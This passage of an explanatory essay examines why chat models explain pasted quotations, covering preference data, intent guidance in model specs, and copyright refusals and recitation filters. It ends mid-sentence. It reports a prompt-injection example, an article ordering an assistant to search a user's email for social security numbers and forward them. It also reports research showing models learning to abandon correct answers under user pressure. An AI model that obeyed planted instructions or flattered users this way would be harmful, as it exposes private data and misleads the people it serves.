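Recent open training recipes rely heavily on AI models to choose the better reply. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a dataset for comparing ways of judging quality, describes preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring a reply) as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks where a program can't check the answer. A program can't check whether a model should explain a quotation or continue it, since both replies can be accurate.

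Developers can also build preference pairs from scores. For LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model family, developers sampled four replies to each prompt from the instruction-tuned model. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored most of these replies from 1 to 10 on qualities including relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. The developers then paired the best and worst replies for DPO. When the prompt is only a quotation, the depth and specificity criteria would probably favor a detailed explanation over a one-line identification. It is less clear how a judge using these criteria would score a word-perfect continuation.

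Developers can also give the judge written principles. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version of the Swiss model family, describes a charter of eleven articles on matters such as response quality, preventing harm and human agency. In a survey, an average of 97.3% of the responses that took a side on each article agreed that chatbots should follow it. The judge, Qwen3 32B, used the charter to score replies on controversial issues from 1 to 9. A line from Lincoln would rarely count as a controversial issue, so such principles probably have little effect on whether a model explains it.

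Written principles do not fully control what an AI judge prefers. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward made of separate, readable criteria. Researchers fitted it to choices that Google's Gemma made using the constitution for Anthropic's Claude as a guide. The fitted reward still favored sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, although the constitution explicitly discourages it.

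The preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct is a well-documented example of a current recipe. It covers 259,922 prompts, about 30,000 of them from WildChat. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, break it down into three parts:

| Part | Pairs | How a reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| Large model against small model | 125,000 | The reply from Qwen3 32B always beats the reply from Qwen3 0.6B |
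| AI judge | 125,000 | GPT-4.1 judges replies from a pool of 23 open models |
| Longer conversations | 10,000 | The final reply from a stronger model beats one from a weaker model |

No person compares the replies in any of these parts. In more than half of the data, no AI model compares them either, because the developers choose the preferred reply by which model wrote it. If Qwen3 32B explained Lincoln's line and Qwen3 0.6B continued it, the record would list the explanation as the preferred reply, though nobody had considered which was more useful. If both explained it, training on the record would only teach the chat model to prefer the larger model's explanation to the smaller one's.

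Ai2 found that pairs need a clear difference in quality. Its first attempt at an updated AI-judged set used mostly strong models and was no better than older data. The team then included replies from weak models in every set of candidates and used the worst reply as the rejected one. These changes raised the average benchmark score from 55.4 to 57.4, and adding the pairs from the large and small Qwen models raised it to 60.4.

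### Which habits the data rewards

Length is the best-documented bias in preference data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B models with RLHF on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to questions, Stack uses votes on a technical forum, and RLCD consists of synthetic conversations. They compared replies of similar length to estimate how much of the reward gain was unrelated to length.

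| Dataset | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored replies only on how close they came to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model to the instruction-tuned one in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may favor long replies, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight replies from the instruction-tuned model did worse on both datasets.

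The reward models exaggerated a slight preference for longer replies in the original data. Balancing the WebGPT data by length removed the correlation between reward and length, but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Singhal and colleagues note that length can be a legitimate aim when a longer reply is more informative.

The bias toward longer replies persists in newer methods. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of rubric-based training in which replies also grew longer. Criteria that require something to be present made up 90.2% of the rubric weight, and longer replies were more likely to meet them. A rubric for Lincoln's line might require the speaker, the date, the occasion and the meaning of "score", each of which would lengthen the reply.

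*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models tend to overvalue lists and jargon as well as length. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found that five to ten simple concepts, such as a reply having several paragraphs with headers, accounted for much of the preference signal in six widely used datasets. Preferences also vary between datasets. According to *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Reddit users prefer jokes and informality, while the annotators of two other datasets dislike them.

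A preference for length and formatting could explain why a chat model gives a long explanation of a six-word quotation. But a preference for length alone can't explain why it comments on a speech instead of continuing it. The Gettysburg Address has about 270 words, which is longer than many explanations, so a bias towards length might even favor reciting it in full. Formatting is a better candidate because an explanation can have headings and bullet points, which would look odd in the middle of a speech. Criteria that reward added information would also favor an explanation.

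Ai2 tried to reduce the length bias in Olmo 3 Instruct. Before filtering, the winner was at least 538 tokens longer than the loser in one-fifth of the AI-judged pairs. The team limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. That limit would exclude from the chat data a pair with a 250-token explanation of the speech and a 20-token identification of it. The model lost some points on mathematics tests when its replies were shorter, but the team almost always preferred the shorter replies when trying out the models by hand.

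Raters' preference for agreement is a weaker explanation for the gloss. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that if raters favor replies that support the user's position, the reward model will too. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) defines sycophancy as agreement with a belief the user has expressed, and somebody who pastes Lincoln's opening has expressed none. Praising the user's choice of quotation would be flattery, which is a different habit.

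### How much preference training adds to instruction tuning

Instruction tuning alone already makes models answer, so preference data may seem unnecessary for explaining what happens to a pasted speech. There is good evidence for this objection. In *Chain of thought prompting, Instruction tuning*, a set of lecture slides, Schmidt (2023) lists text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model with basically the same functionality as ChatGPT but no RLHF. Models saved before and after preference training give a more precise comparison. These are the results for Olmo 3 Instruct at two sizes:

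| Test | 7B before DPO | 7B after DPO | 32B before DPO | 32B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 69.7 |

DPO had much more effect on how often a judge preferred the models' replies than on basic instruction following. IFEval and IFBench check whether a reply meets precise requirements, such as a word limit. The IFEval scores hardly changed, which suggests the models could already follow ordinary instructions. In AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares each reply with one from a reference model, and the score is corrected for length. That score nearly doubled for the smaller model and rose by more than 27 points for the larger one.

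Human judges similarly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 in 73.4% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1, as in the worked example. Both models were trained to answer using the same kind of demonstrations, so preference training must have changed the quality or type of answer.

Other comparisons suggest that instruction tuning makes the larger change and preference training adjusts the result. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) estimates how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step. On a story-writing task, instruction tuning caused the biggest drop. The value then fell from 2.35 to 2.17 with DPO and to 2.19 with reinforcement learning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) follows specific habits through three training stages of Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model. Habits from instruction tuning grew stronger or weaker in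 later stages, with no clear pattern, but generally persisted.

None of these studies measures pasted speeches separately. The evidence supports the objection about answering in general, but it doesn't show how much preference training affects whether a model names the speech, explains it, asks a question or continues it. A small average change across all prompts could hide a large change on pasted speeches.

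Preference training can also change a behavior that appears nowhere in the data. Blank and colleagues asked models factual questions and then insisted that their correct answers were wrong. Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after DPO. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 preference records contained a factual correction by the user, and in none of them did the model abandon a correct answer. The increase probably came from the difference between the models that wrote the replies, since Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When the researchers trained only on pairs from these two models, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected replies, it fell to 0.6%.

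A habit of explaining quotations might spread in the same way. If the model that writes the winning replies explains pasted lines more often than the one that writes the losing replies, the trained model could pick up the habit without seeing a pasted line. Whether training strengthened or weakened the habit would depend on the pair of models. In the original version of Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a different mix of models, the tendency to give in fell slightly after DPO.

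## How an assistant interprets text pasted without a request

Text pasted without a request is ambiguous, and people would also disagree about how to read it. A chat model's reply to Lincoln's line therefore depends on an assumption about whether the user wants it explained or continued. Anyone who compares the two kinds of reply has to make an assumption about this too.

### Five ways to read a bare paste

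| What the sender may want | Clues that favor this reading | A fitting reply |
|---|---|---|
| To find out where the text comes from | A short, distinctive phrase, perhaps in quotation marks | The speaker, date and occasion |
| To understand it | Old or difficult wording, or earlier questions about history | An explanation |
| To have it checked | A long text with mistakes in it, or earlier talk of an essay | Corrections |
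| To get the next words | A break in mid-sentence, a trailing ellipsis, or a writing application | A continuation |
| Nothing yet, because the message went too early | A break in mid-word, or a long document with no comment | A question |

Some clues fit more than one reading. Text that stops mid-sentence could mean that the user wants the rest or pressed Enter by accident. Length is also a clue. A user who sends six words of a speech may not know the rest, while one who pastes all 270 words already has the text and probably wants something done with it.

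Bayes' rule describes how a clue should change the estimate of what the user wants:

P(reading | clue) = P(clue | reading) × P(reading) / P(clue)

Suppose that 60% of people who send "Four score and seven years ago" want information about it, 15% want the next words and 25% want something else. Suppose also that people who want the next words are much more likely than the others to add an ellipsis. These numbers are invented.

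| Reading | Before the clue | Share who would add an ellipsis | After seeing an ellipsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the line | 60% | 5% | 29% |
| The next words | 15% | 40% | 59% |
| Something else | 25% | 5% | 12% |

Three dots are enough here to make continuation the best guess. A chat model doesn't need to do this calculation to behave similarly, since training could have taught it that different replies tend to follow different messages.

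### When a guess is better than a question

Even the best guess may be wrong, so the model could ask the user instead. Let a question cost the user 1 unit of effort, a wrong guess cost w units and a correct guess cost nothing. If the guess is right with probability p, asking is better only when:

(1 − p) × w > 1

If a wrong guess is no more trouble for the user than a question, because either way they have to send one more message, guessing is never worse, however unsure the model is. If a wrong guess is three times as much trouble, for instance because the user has to read a long reply first, asking is better when the model is less than two-thirds sure. For a program that can send emails or spend money, a mistake might be 100 times as bad as a question, and the program should then ask unless it is more than 99% sure.

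When a user pastes a line from Lincoln without a request, a chat model should usually guess what the user wants and keep the reply short. It can name the speech in one sentence and offer the full text. That reply gives most users part of what they want and makes a wrong guess easy to correct.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI discussed messages with "no instructions at all". For example, a user might paste an error message hoping for an explanation, paste code and test failures hoping for a fix, or send an image hoping for a description. Under the spec, the assistant should try to follow the user's intent. If the intent is unclear, it should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate.

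Text such as an error message is easier to interpret than a famous speech. Hardly anybody who pastes an error message wants the assistant to continue it, but people do sometimes want the rest of a speech.

Under the same version, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and avoid trivial questions. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that it can help with a different Rochester. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, it should ask for details, because a generic card would be of little use. Lincoln's opening is closer to the Rochester case, since one source is far more likely than any other and a short answer is immediately useful.

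OpenAI gave intent more prominence in the October 29, 2026 version of its Model Spec, which is organized around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, interprets the new guidance as asking the model to cover all the likely meanings of an ambiguous question if possible, and to seek clarification as needed. For a pasted line, that could mean briefly identifying the speech and offering to continue it.

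*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on the use of context, such as earlier conversations and stored memories. The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference. So if a user once asked for the whole of Hamlet's soliloquy, the model shouldn't assume they want every later quotation recited. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details have changed.

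Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The complaint also applies to text pasted without a request, because a rule to follow the user's intent doesn't settle whether a person who sends half a sentence wants it explained or finished.

Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models is similar but relies more on judgment than on specific rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. Rewriting an essay's content when the user only wanted better flow would be too liberal.

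If a user pastes Lincoln's opening, a reply of "our fathers" alone might be too literal, and a 900-word essay on the Civil War would probably be too liberal. Askell and Carlsmith warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and tell it to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. They also say that asking unnecessary questions during simple agentic tasks makes a model annoying. Both companies therefore want a model that sometimes guesses and sometimes asks, but neither gives a threshold for when to ask.

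### Pasted words as information

Pasted text can contain instructions. In his inaugural address, John F. Kennedy told his fellow Americans to "ask what you can do for your country". If a user pastes that speech, the assistant shouldn't treat Kennedy's command as the user's request.

OpenAI has an explicit rule for this. In the 2025 version, quoted text, structured data, attachments and tool output have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user pastes text without marking it, the model should try to infer where it begins and ends and treat it as quoted. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 update clarified how models should handle such implicitly quoted instructions.

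The rule mainly protects users from malicious text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for help writing an email that summarizes it. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security numbers) and forward the results to an outside address. The assistant should write the summary without running the search, and ask the user about the suspicious line. Mowshowitz found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 version, so the rule probably still applies.

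In a related distinction, Askell and Carlsmith use "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, including Anthropic, the companies that build on its models, and users. When a user pastes a speech by Lincoln or Kennedy, only the user is a principal.

These rules allow a model to continue a pasted speech, since continuing Kennedy's address doesn't mean obeying anything in it. The rules concern whose instructions a model should follow. The choice between explaining the speech and continuing it depends on what the user wants.

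### How often models ask

These documents describe what the companies want, and both companies say their models may fall short of it. In a March 2026 explainer, OpenAI called the Model Spec partly a description and partly a target. When OpenAI tested its models' compliance with the document, GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The tests covered the whole document, from safety to tone, so a model could score well and still handle ambiguous messages badly.

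Research on real conversations suggests that models ask for clarification too rarely. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh et al., 2025) examines how the two sides of a conversation establish that they understand each other. It compares logs from WildChat and Bing Chat, where people talk to a model, with logs from MultiWOZ, where a person plays the assistant in tasks such as booking a hotel. The models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early failures of understanding also predicted later breakdowns in the conversation.

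Part of that gap may come from differences between the tasks. A human booking agent has to ask for the dates before booking a hotel, but a model can always write some reply to a vague message without asking anything. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that models seldom ask than that they should ask three times as often. Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from situations in which models had failed to check what users meant, and leading models did poorly on it.

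Chat models may reply with a question when a message gives them almost nothing to interpret, as Claude Opus 5 did when it received only dashes. But a model can recognise a line from a famous speech and write plenty about it, which lets it guess what the user wants. Models seem to guess rather than ask when they can.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that preference data may lead models to guess what a user wants instead of asking. Judges usually compare replies without seeing how the conversation continues. A clarifying question contains no answer, so judges can easily prefer a confident guess, even if the question would have led to a better result.

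They instead judge a reply by the conversation it leads to. For each ambiguous question, they simulate users who mean different things by it. If the model asks a clarifying question, each simulated user answers according to their own meaning, and the model then gives a final answer. They prefer the reply that leads to the best final answers across these users.

If 60% of users want Lincoln's line explained and 40% want the rest of the speech, explaining it immediately satisfies 60% of them. Asking users which they want can satisfy everyone one turn later, if the model understands the answer. A judge who sees only the first reply would probably still choose the explanation.

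The researchers tested the method on factual questions with several valid interpretations. Training on these labels improved F1 by 5% over training on the usual preference labels. F1 is a score that falls if a system misses correct answers or gives wrong ones. In a separate test of whether a model could tell when it needed to ask a question, the method improved accuracy by 3%. These gains are modest, and it is uncertain how well the method would work on text pasted without a request, because a factual question already contains one.

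### Looking for bare pastes in conversation logs

This behavior matters more in practice if a larger share of users paste text without a request. OpenAI's count of "continuation style" prompts for InstructGPT is a poor estimate of that share in today's chat applications, because most of the prompts came from the OpenAI Playground and such prompts may include a request to continue.

A researcher could learn more from the real conversations in WildChat by selecting opening messages that consist only of pasted text and reading what each user sent next. A second message such as "no, finish it" would show that the user wanted a continuation, while "thanks, when did he say this?" would suggest that an explanation was welcome. Users who left without replying would be harder to classify, since they may have been satisfied or given up.

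Such a count would also be biased, because people who have learned that chat models explain quotations will add "continue" when they want the rest. Text still pasted without a request would then come mostly from people who want something else, so the model's habit would look better suited to its users than it was before they learned this.

### One speech in four situations

If a user pastes only the opening line of the Gettysburg Address, the assistant can name the speech, explain "four score" and offer the full text. ChatGPT did most of this in a 2023 reply to Benzon. It may have replied this way because it inferred what the user wanted, or out of a habit learned from examples of explained quotations.

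If the user pastes the whole speech, there is nothing left to continue. The user is also less likely to want the speech identified, since someone who has copied all of it has probably seen its title. The user may want a summary, an analysis or a comparison with another version, or may be about to send the request separately. With so many possible tasks, a detailed response based on a guess is more likely to be wrong, so the assistant has more reason to ask. Earlier messages can show what the user wants. If the user has just written "I'm going to send you two speeches to compare", the assistant should acknowledge the first and wait for the second. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model to assume that earlier context still matters when this is plausible.

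Adding "continue" after the opening line removes most of the doubt about what the user wants. The word is outside the quotation and comes from the user, so it counts as an instruction. Cornelißen notes that, under the 2026 rules, an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. The assistant should therefore continue the speech even if stored memories suggest that the user likes historical explanations.

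A request to continue a public-domain speech works because the model has usually memorised the words, instruction tuning has taught it to do what users ask, and copyright gives it no reason to refuse. The chat format stays the same, and the assistant recites the speech inside its own message. The request is still slightly ambiguous, because "continue" could mean Lincoln's actual words or new text in his style, but for such a famous opening the actual words are the better guess. If the user pastes the first page of an unpublished story, the model has to invent the continuation.

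An explicit request can still fail if the model can't easily tell it from the surrounding text. The Czech linguists got far fewer refusals when they put their request after a long passage instead of before it. If "continue" were inside the quotation marks, or at the foot of a copied web page, the assistant would have good reason to treat it as part of the pasted text.

A developer can supply the request before the user types anything. If the developer instructs the model in the system prompt to complete whatever text it receives and output only the completion, the right response to "Four score and seven years ago" pasted alone begins with "our fathers". OpenAI's rules rank a developer's instructions above a user's, so a user who typed "explain this" might also get a completion.

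Asking what the user wants would be a mistake in an application that expects a completion, because the program could insert the question into the user's document. The model can't detect whether a person will read its output. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who wants Python code translated into JavaScript with no other output, where the assistant should make a reasonable assumption about where the code will run instead of asking.

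In a cooking application, a polite redirection would fit the developer's purpose better than explaining Lincoln's line or reciting the speech. OpenAI gives the example of a recipe assistant that receives a request for sports news and steers the user back to food, and Lincoln's line would be just as far off topic.

### The case against guessing

Users who wanted the next words can reasonably complain that they gave the model the start of a text and got an account of its history instead. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that models often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request and frustrate users who had another in mind. OpenAI's 2026 document, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes a similar warning about a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants.

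A model also has good reason to continue the text. Writing the start of the desired output is a natural way to ask for the rest, and OpenAI once told its labellers to accept it as a request. A continuation is easy to judge, and the model doesn't have to guess why the user pasted the text. If the user wanted an explanation instead, they can ask for one as easily as they could have asked for a continuation.

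The complaint that chat models explain a quotation instead of continuing it has limited force when the quotation is only six words long. When the model gives a short explanation and offers the full text, a user who wanted the speech only has to reply "continue". If the model continued the speech by default, people who don't recognise the line would get 250 words of nineteenth-century prose with no indication of who wrote them, unless the model added a note at the end.

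An assistant has much more reason to ask what the user wants when the pasted text is a long passage of the user's own writing than when it is a famous speech. Somebody who pastes three pages of a novel that stop in the middle of a scene may want the next paragraph, an edit or an opinion. The assistant can't use the text's fame to guess which, and a full critique takes time to read and may be unwelcome. A one-line question would be better, unless the application or an earlier message has already made the purpose clear.

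## When a model declines or is stopped from reciting

When a chat model explains Lincoln's opening line, a user who then types "continue" will usually get the rest of the speech. With a song or a more recent speech, the model may apologize instead, or its text may break off mid-sentence. These results have different causes from the habit of explaining quotations, though they can look similar to someone who only wanted the words.

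### Three outcomes and their signs

Developers can train a model to decline to reproduce certain texts, such as song lyrics. As with other refusals, they train it on example responses that decline the request, or on preference data that ranks a refusal above the lyrics. They can also run an output filter, which is software outside the model that blocks its output or cuts it off. In that case, the model may have predicted the next words correctly, but the filter keeps them from reaching the user.

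| | Answer about the text | Trained refusal | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A complete reply about the speech | A complete reply stating that the model can't provide the text, often with an offer of something else | Text that stops in mid-sentence, an empty reply or an error message |
| What a developer's program receives | A normal end | A normal end | Often a code that gives the reason for the stop |
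| Where it comes from | The model | The model | Separate software |

A reply that stops mid-sentence suggests outside interference, because a model tuned on finished answers should almost never predict its end marker there. But a length limit or a lost connection can also cut a sentence short, so the stop code is better evidence of why the reply ended.

Asking the model directly for the text usually shows whether its first reply was an answer or a refusal. If a model explains a pasted line from Lincoln and then recites the speech when asked, its first reply was not a refusal.

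The reason a model gives for refusing is less reliable. The model generates that reason the same way it generates any other text, and it may cite copyright for withholding a text that is free to copy or one that it hasn't memorised.

### Which speeches are under copyright

Copyright begins automatically when somebody writes down an original text, and fame doesn't end it. In the United States, anything published before 1931 is now in the public domain, meaning that anyone may copy it. Work that federal officials prepare as part of their duties is also in the public domain.

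| Text | Status in the United States | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln's Gettysburg Address (1863) | Public domain | Age |
| Kennedy's inaugural address (1961) | Generally treated as public domain | Work of the federal government |
| Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" (1963) | Under copyright | King was a private citizen and registered the speech |
| Carl Sagan's "Pale Blue Dot" passage (1994) | Under copyright, normally until the end of 2066 | From a book by an author who died in 1996 |
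| Barack Obama's Democratic convention speech (2004) | Under copyright by default | Obama was a state senator speaking at a party event |

The broadcaster CBS argued in court that King had lost the copyright to his speech by delivering it to a vast audience without a copyright notice. In 1999 a federal appeals court disagreed, because performing a work in public does not by itself count as publishing it.

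Legal status has little to do with whether a model can recite a speech. King's speech is under copyright and Lincoln's is not, but people have copied King's all over the web, so a large base model has probably memorised much of both speeches. Comparing them can test whether copyright causes a chat model to explain a pasted line instead of continuing it. If it does, the model should explain King's opening line and continue Lincoln's. If the model explains both lines and treats the speeches differently only when the user asks for the full text, the limits on reciting are separate from the habit of explaining.

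### OpenAI's rule on creators' rights

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to respect creators and their intellectual property while still trying to be helpful. The rule is at the root level, so neither developers nor users can override it. A developer building a library assistant, for example, couldn't authorize it to reproduce whole copyrighted books.

In one example, a user requests the lyrics of a song that is not in the public domain. The model should say that it can't provide the full lyrics and offer an analysis of the themes. In another, a user wants to read a paywalled news article from 2020 about COVID. The model should decline to bypass the paywall and ask what the user wants to know about that period.

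An earlier version of OpenAI's rule was the same, but its model reply to the lyrics request was just "Sorry, I can't help with that." The longer reply reflects a general change that began with GPT-5, when OpenAI started training its models to give partial help in most cases instead of a flat refusal. Refusals are now harder to recognise because an offer to discuss a song's themes resembles the explanation a user would get after pasting the text without instructions. The only difference may be the statement that the model can't provide the text.

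The rule is less strict about text that the user supplies. OpenAI allows limited requests to translate, summarise, format or correct such text, and the model should assume that the user has the right to provide it. Somebody who already has a text gains little access from a translation. But the model should not fill in missing parts of restricted material. OpenAI's examples don't include a speech, but the rules suggest the following replies:

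| What the user sends | Reply that fits the rules |
|---|---|
| The first line of "I Have a Dream", with no request | Name the speech and explain the line |
| The same line and "give me the rest" | Decline the full text and offer a summary |
| The complete speech and "translate this into German" | Translate it |
| Half of the speech and "add the other half" | Work with the half supplied, without adding the rest |
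| The first line of the Gettysburg Address and "give me the rest" | Recite it |

It is unclear how much of King's speech a model could quote, because the rule sets no word limit. The refusal in the lyrics example concerns the full lyrics, so a short quotation may be allowed.

The Model Spec covers what the model itself should do. OpenAI says it may also take precautions at the system level, such as blocking specific requests or responding to reports of unauthorized content. Its systems could therefore block a request even when the Model Spec favors a full answer.

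### Why GPT-4 stopped in the middle of a Sagan quotation

Around January 2024, a developer was using GPT-4 to turn audio transcripts into readable text. One speaker had quoted Carl Sagan's reflection on a photograph of Earth as a pale blue dot. The developer reported in *Sagan's Blue Dot bug*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that two GPT-4 models told to format the passage almost always stopped after the words "everyone you love, everyone you know, everyone you've".

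The developer's program received the shortened text without an error. It read only the reply's text, so it would have missed any stop code. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 stopped at roughly the same point and the site reported a policy violation.

A trained refusal is an unlikely explanation, because the model would have had to predict its end marker right after "everyone you've". The forum users mostly disagreed about what kind of outside check was responsible. The developer suspected a detector for repetitive output, because the cut came at the third "everyone you" and people had been getting strange results a few weeks earlier by asking ChatGPT to repeat a word many times. Others thought OpenAI was blocking word-for-word training data because the New York Times had recently sued it.

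One participant tried the passage on a version of GPT-3.5 that completes plain text and posted logs of two tests. Both logs show the stop code "content_filter" and no output. Judging by the token counts, one prompt was the first two sentences of the passage and the other was a much longer stretch. A completion model would normally continue such a text, so a filter evidently stopped it.

The logs don't show what triggered the filter. The passage keeps repeating "everyone" and then "every", so a repetition detector that checked text before releasing it could have stopped both runs. But another participant reported that a well-known quotation from the German pastor Martin Niemöller still came through, although it repeats the same sentence pattern throughout. A copyright filter therefore seems somewhat more likely, but the cause is unconfirmed. The participants who called the cut intended behavior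 did not cite a statement from OpenAI.

The developer had supplied every word of the passage and wanted only better formatting. Under rules OpenAI later published, a model should fulfill such a request. A filter that checks only the output can't distinguish text the user supplied from text the model memorized.

### A documented filter in Google's Gemini

Google lists recitation among the reasons one of its models may stop. Google Cloud's developer reference has separate codes for a natural end, the length limit and a safety problem, and another, RECITATION, for responses the system stopped because of "unauthorized citations". On its page for the Gemini interface, Google says only that the system flagged the content "for recitation reasons".

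With these codes, a program can tell a filtered reply from one that ran out of space, even if both end mid-sentence. Neither definition specifies how long a match must be or which texts count.

A simple recitation filter could store every run of 20 consecutive words from a collection of books. Each time the model adds a word, the filter would look up the latest 20 words of output and end the reply if they match a stored run. A passage recited from one of the books would match as soon as its twentieth word appears. Original prose would rarely be stopped, because it hardly ever matches a book for 20 words in a row.

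The 20-word threshold is a compromise. A filter that needs only six matching words would stop common phrases and short quotations, while one that needs 100 would raise fewer false alarms but let a long paragraph through before acting. If the program shows each word immediately, the user sees a fragment that suddenly ends, but if it checks the whole reply first, the user may see nothing. A filter of this kind would cut a given passage at the same word every time, as long as the model reproduced it exactly. That fits the Sagan case, though so does a detector that reacts to the third "everyone you".

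### The legal pressure to limit recitation

Companies have a strong reason to prevent recitation, because rights holders can use it as evidence in court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its complaint included long passages from its articles that GPT-4 had reproduced almost word for word. OpenAI responded that such recitation was a rare bug and that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts. In spring 2025 the judge allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead.

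Lawsuits and refusals are more directly connected in the case that music publishers brought against Anthropic over song lyrics in October 2023. In an agreement that the court approved in January 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and applying them to new models. That commitment may be part of the reason when a Claude model declines to print a song.

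In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court treated the memorised lyrics inside the model as copies and held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the output. OpenAI could still appeal.

After its win against OpenAI, GEMA won again in the same court in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno (*Nach Erfolg gegen OpenAI*, 2026). Suno has to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). Part of the court's reasoning would apply equally to text. The court found four separate infringements: copying songs for training, holding memorised songs in the model, offering that model to the public, and producing the songs as output (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).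 It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in a compressed and slightly inexact form.

A refusal or an output filter deals only with the last of these four. If other courts adopt this reasoning, a company could be liable for a memorised song even if its model never prints it, and would have to license the song or keep it out of the model. The law is not settled, though. The Freelance notes that the Munich ruling directly contradicts a British court's decision in a case the picture agency Getty brought against Stability AI.

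### When public-domain text gets blocked

None of these cases gives a company a reason to withhold the Gettysburg Address. A filter may still block it, because the filter compares wording and can't determine a text's legal status. Many copyrighted books quote Lincoln's speech in full. If a developer added those books to the texts a filter checks against without removing the speech, the filter would treat Lincoln's sentences as protected text.

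This mistake is especially likely with texts that are free to copy. Models memorise the texts people copy most, and many of these, such as old Bible translations, are free to use. A participant in *Sagan's Blue Dot bug* likewise suspected that many of the most repeated quotations in the training data are old enough to use freely.

A filter can be very good at detecting recitation and still be wrong about copyright in most of the replies it blocks. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 replies contain long recited passages, 700 from texts that are free to reproduce and 300 from texts protected by copyright, and that a filter catches 90% of each. It would block 630 free passages and 270 protected ones, so 70% of its blocks would be mistakes. If the developer added a list that correctly cleared 95% of the free passages, about 32 mistaken blocks would remain, or roughly one in ten of all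 blocks.

Filters can also stop text that few people would call a quotation. In *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, a thread on a Google Cloud forum, a developer describes asking Gemini for a PHP function that works with a local database and getting RECITATION as the finish reason. Code for such a routine task tends to look similar everywhere, so a match with existing code is weak evidence of copying.

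Trained refusals go wrong for a different reason, which is uncertainty about whether a text is protected. A model that can name Lincoln and the year 1863 has all the information it needs to recite his speech, but texts of uncertain date or authorship are harder. The developer in the Sagan thread argued that a model can't be expected to know the copyright law of some 200 countries, which is a fair point about difficult cases. If a company considers reciting a protected text 20 times as bad as withholding a free one, its model should decline whenever the chance of protection is above about 5%. For a poem from around 1930, the chance could easily be higher than that even if the poem is in the public domain.

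A user who gets a wrong refusal at least knows what happened and can look the text up elsewhere. Cutting text without a warning is worse, particularly when a program handles the output, because a transcript missing half of a quotation looks finished and nobody knows to restore the rest. The developer in *Sagan's Blue Dot bug* reported the problem in about 30% of the transcripts and asked OpenAI to return an error instead of silently shortening the text.

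## What post-training changes in the model and what it leaves

Post-training mostly leaves memorised texts in place and changes how readily the model recites them. If it erased those texts, developers wouldn't need refusals or output filters to prevent recitation.

### Memory and disposition

A model that has memorised a text is disposed to recite it only if ordinary prompts, such as a pasted first line, make it do so. It can have the memory without the disposition, because a full recitation depends on two probabilities:

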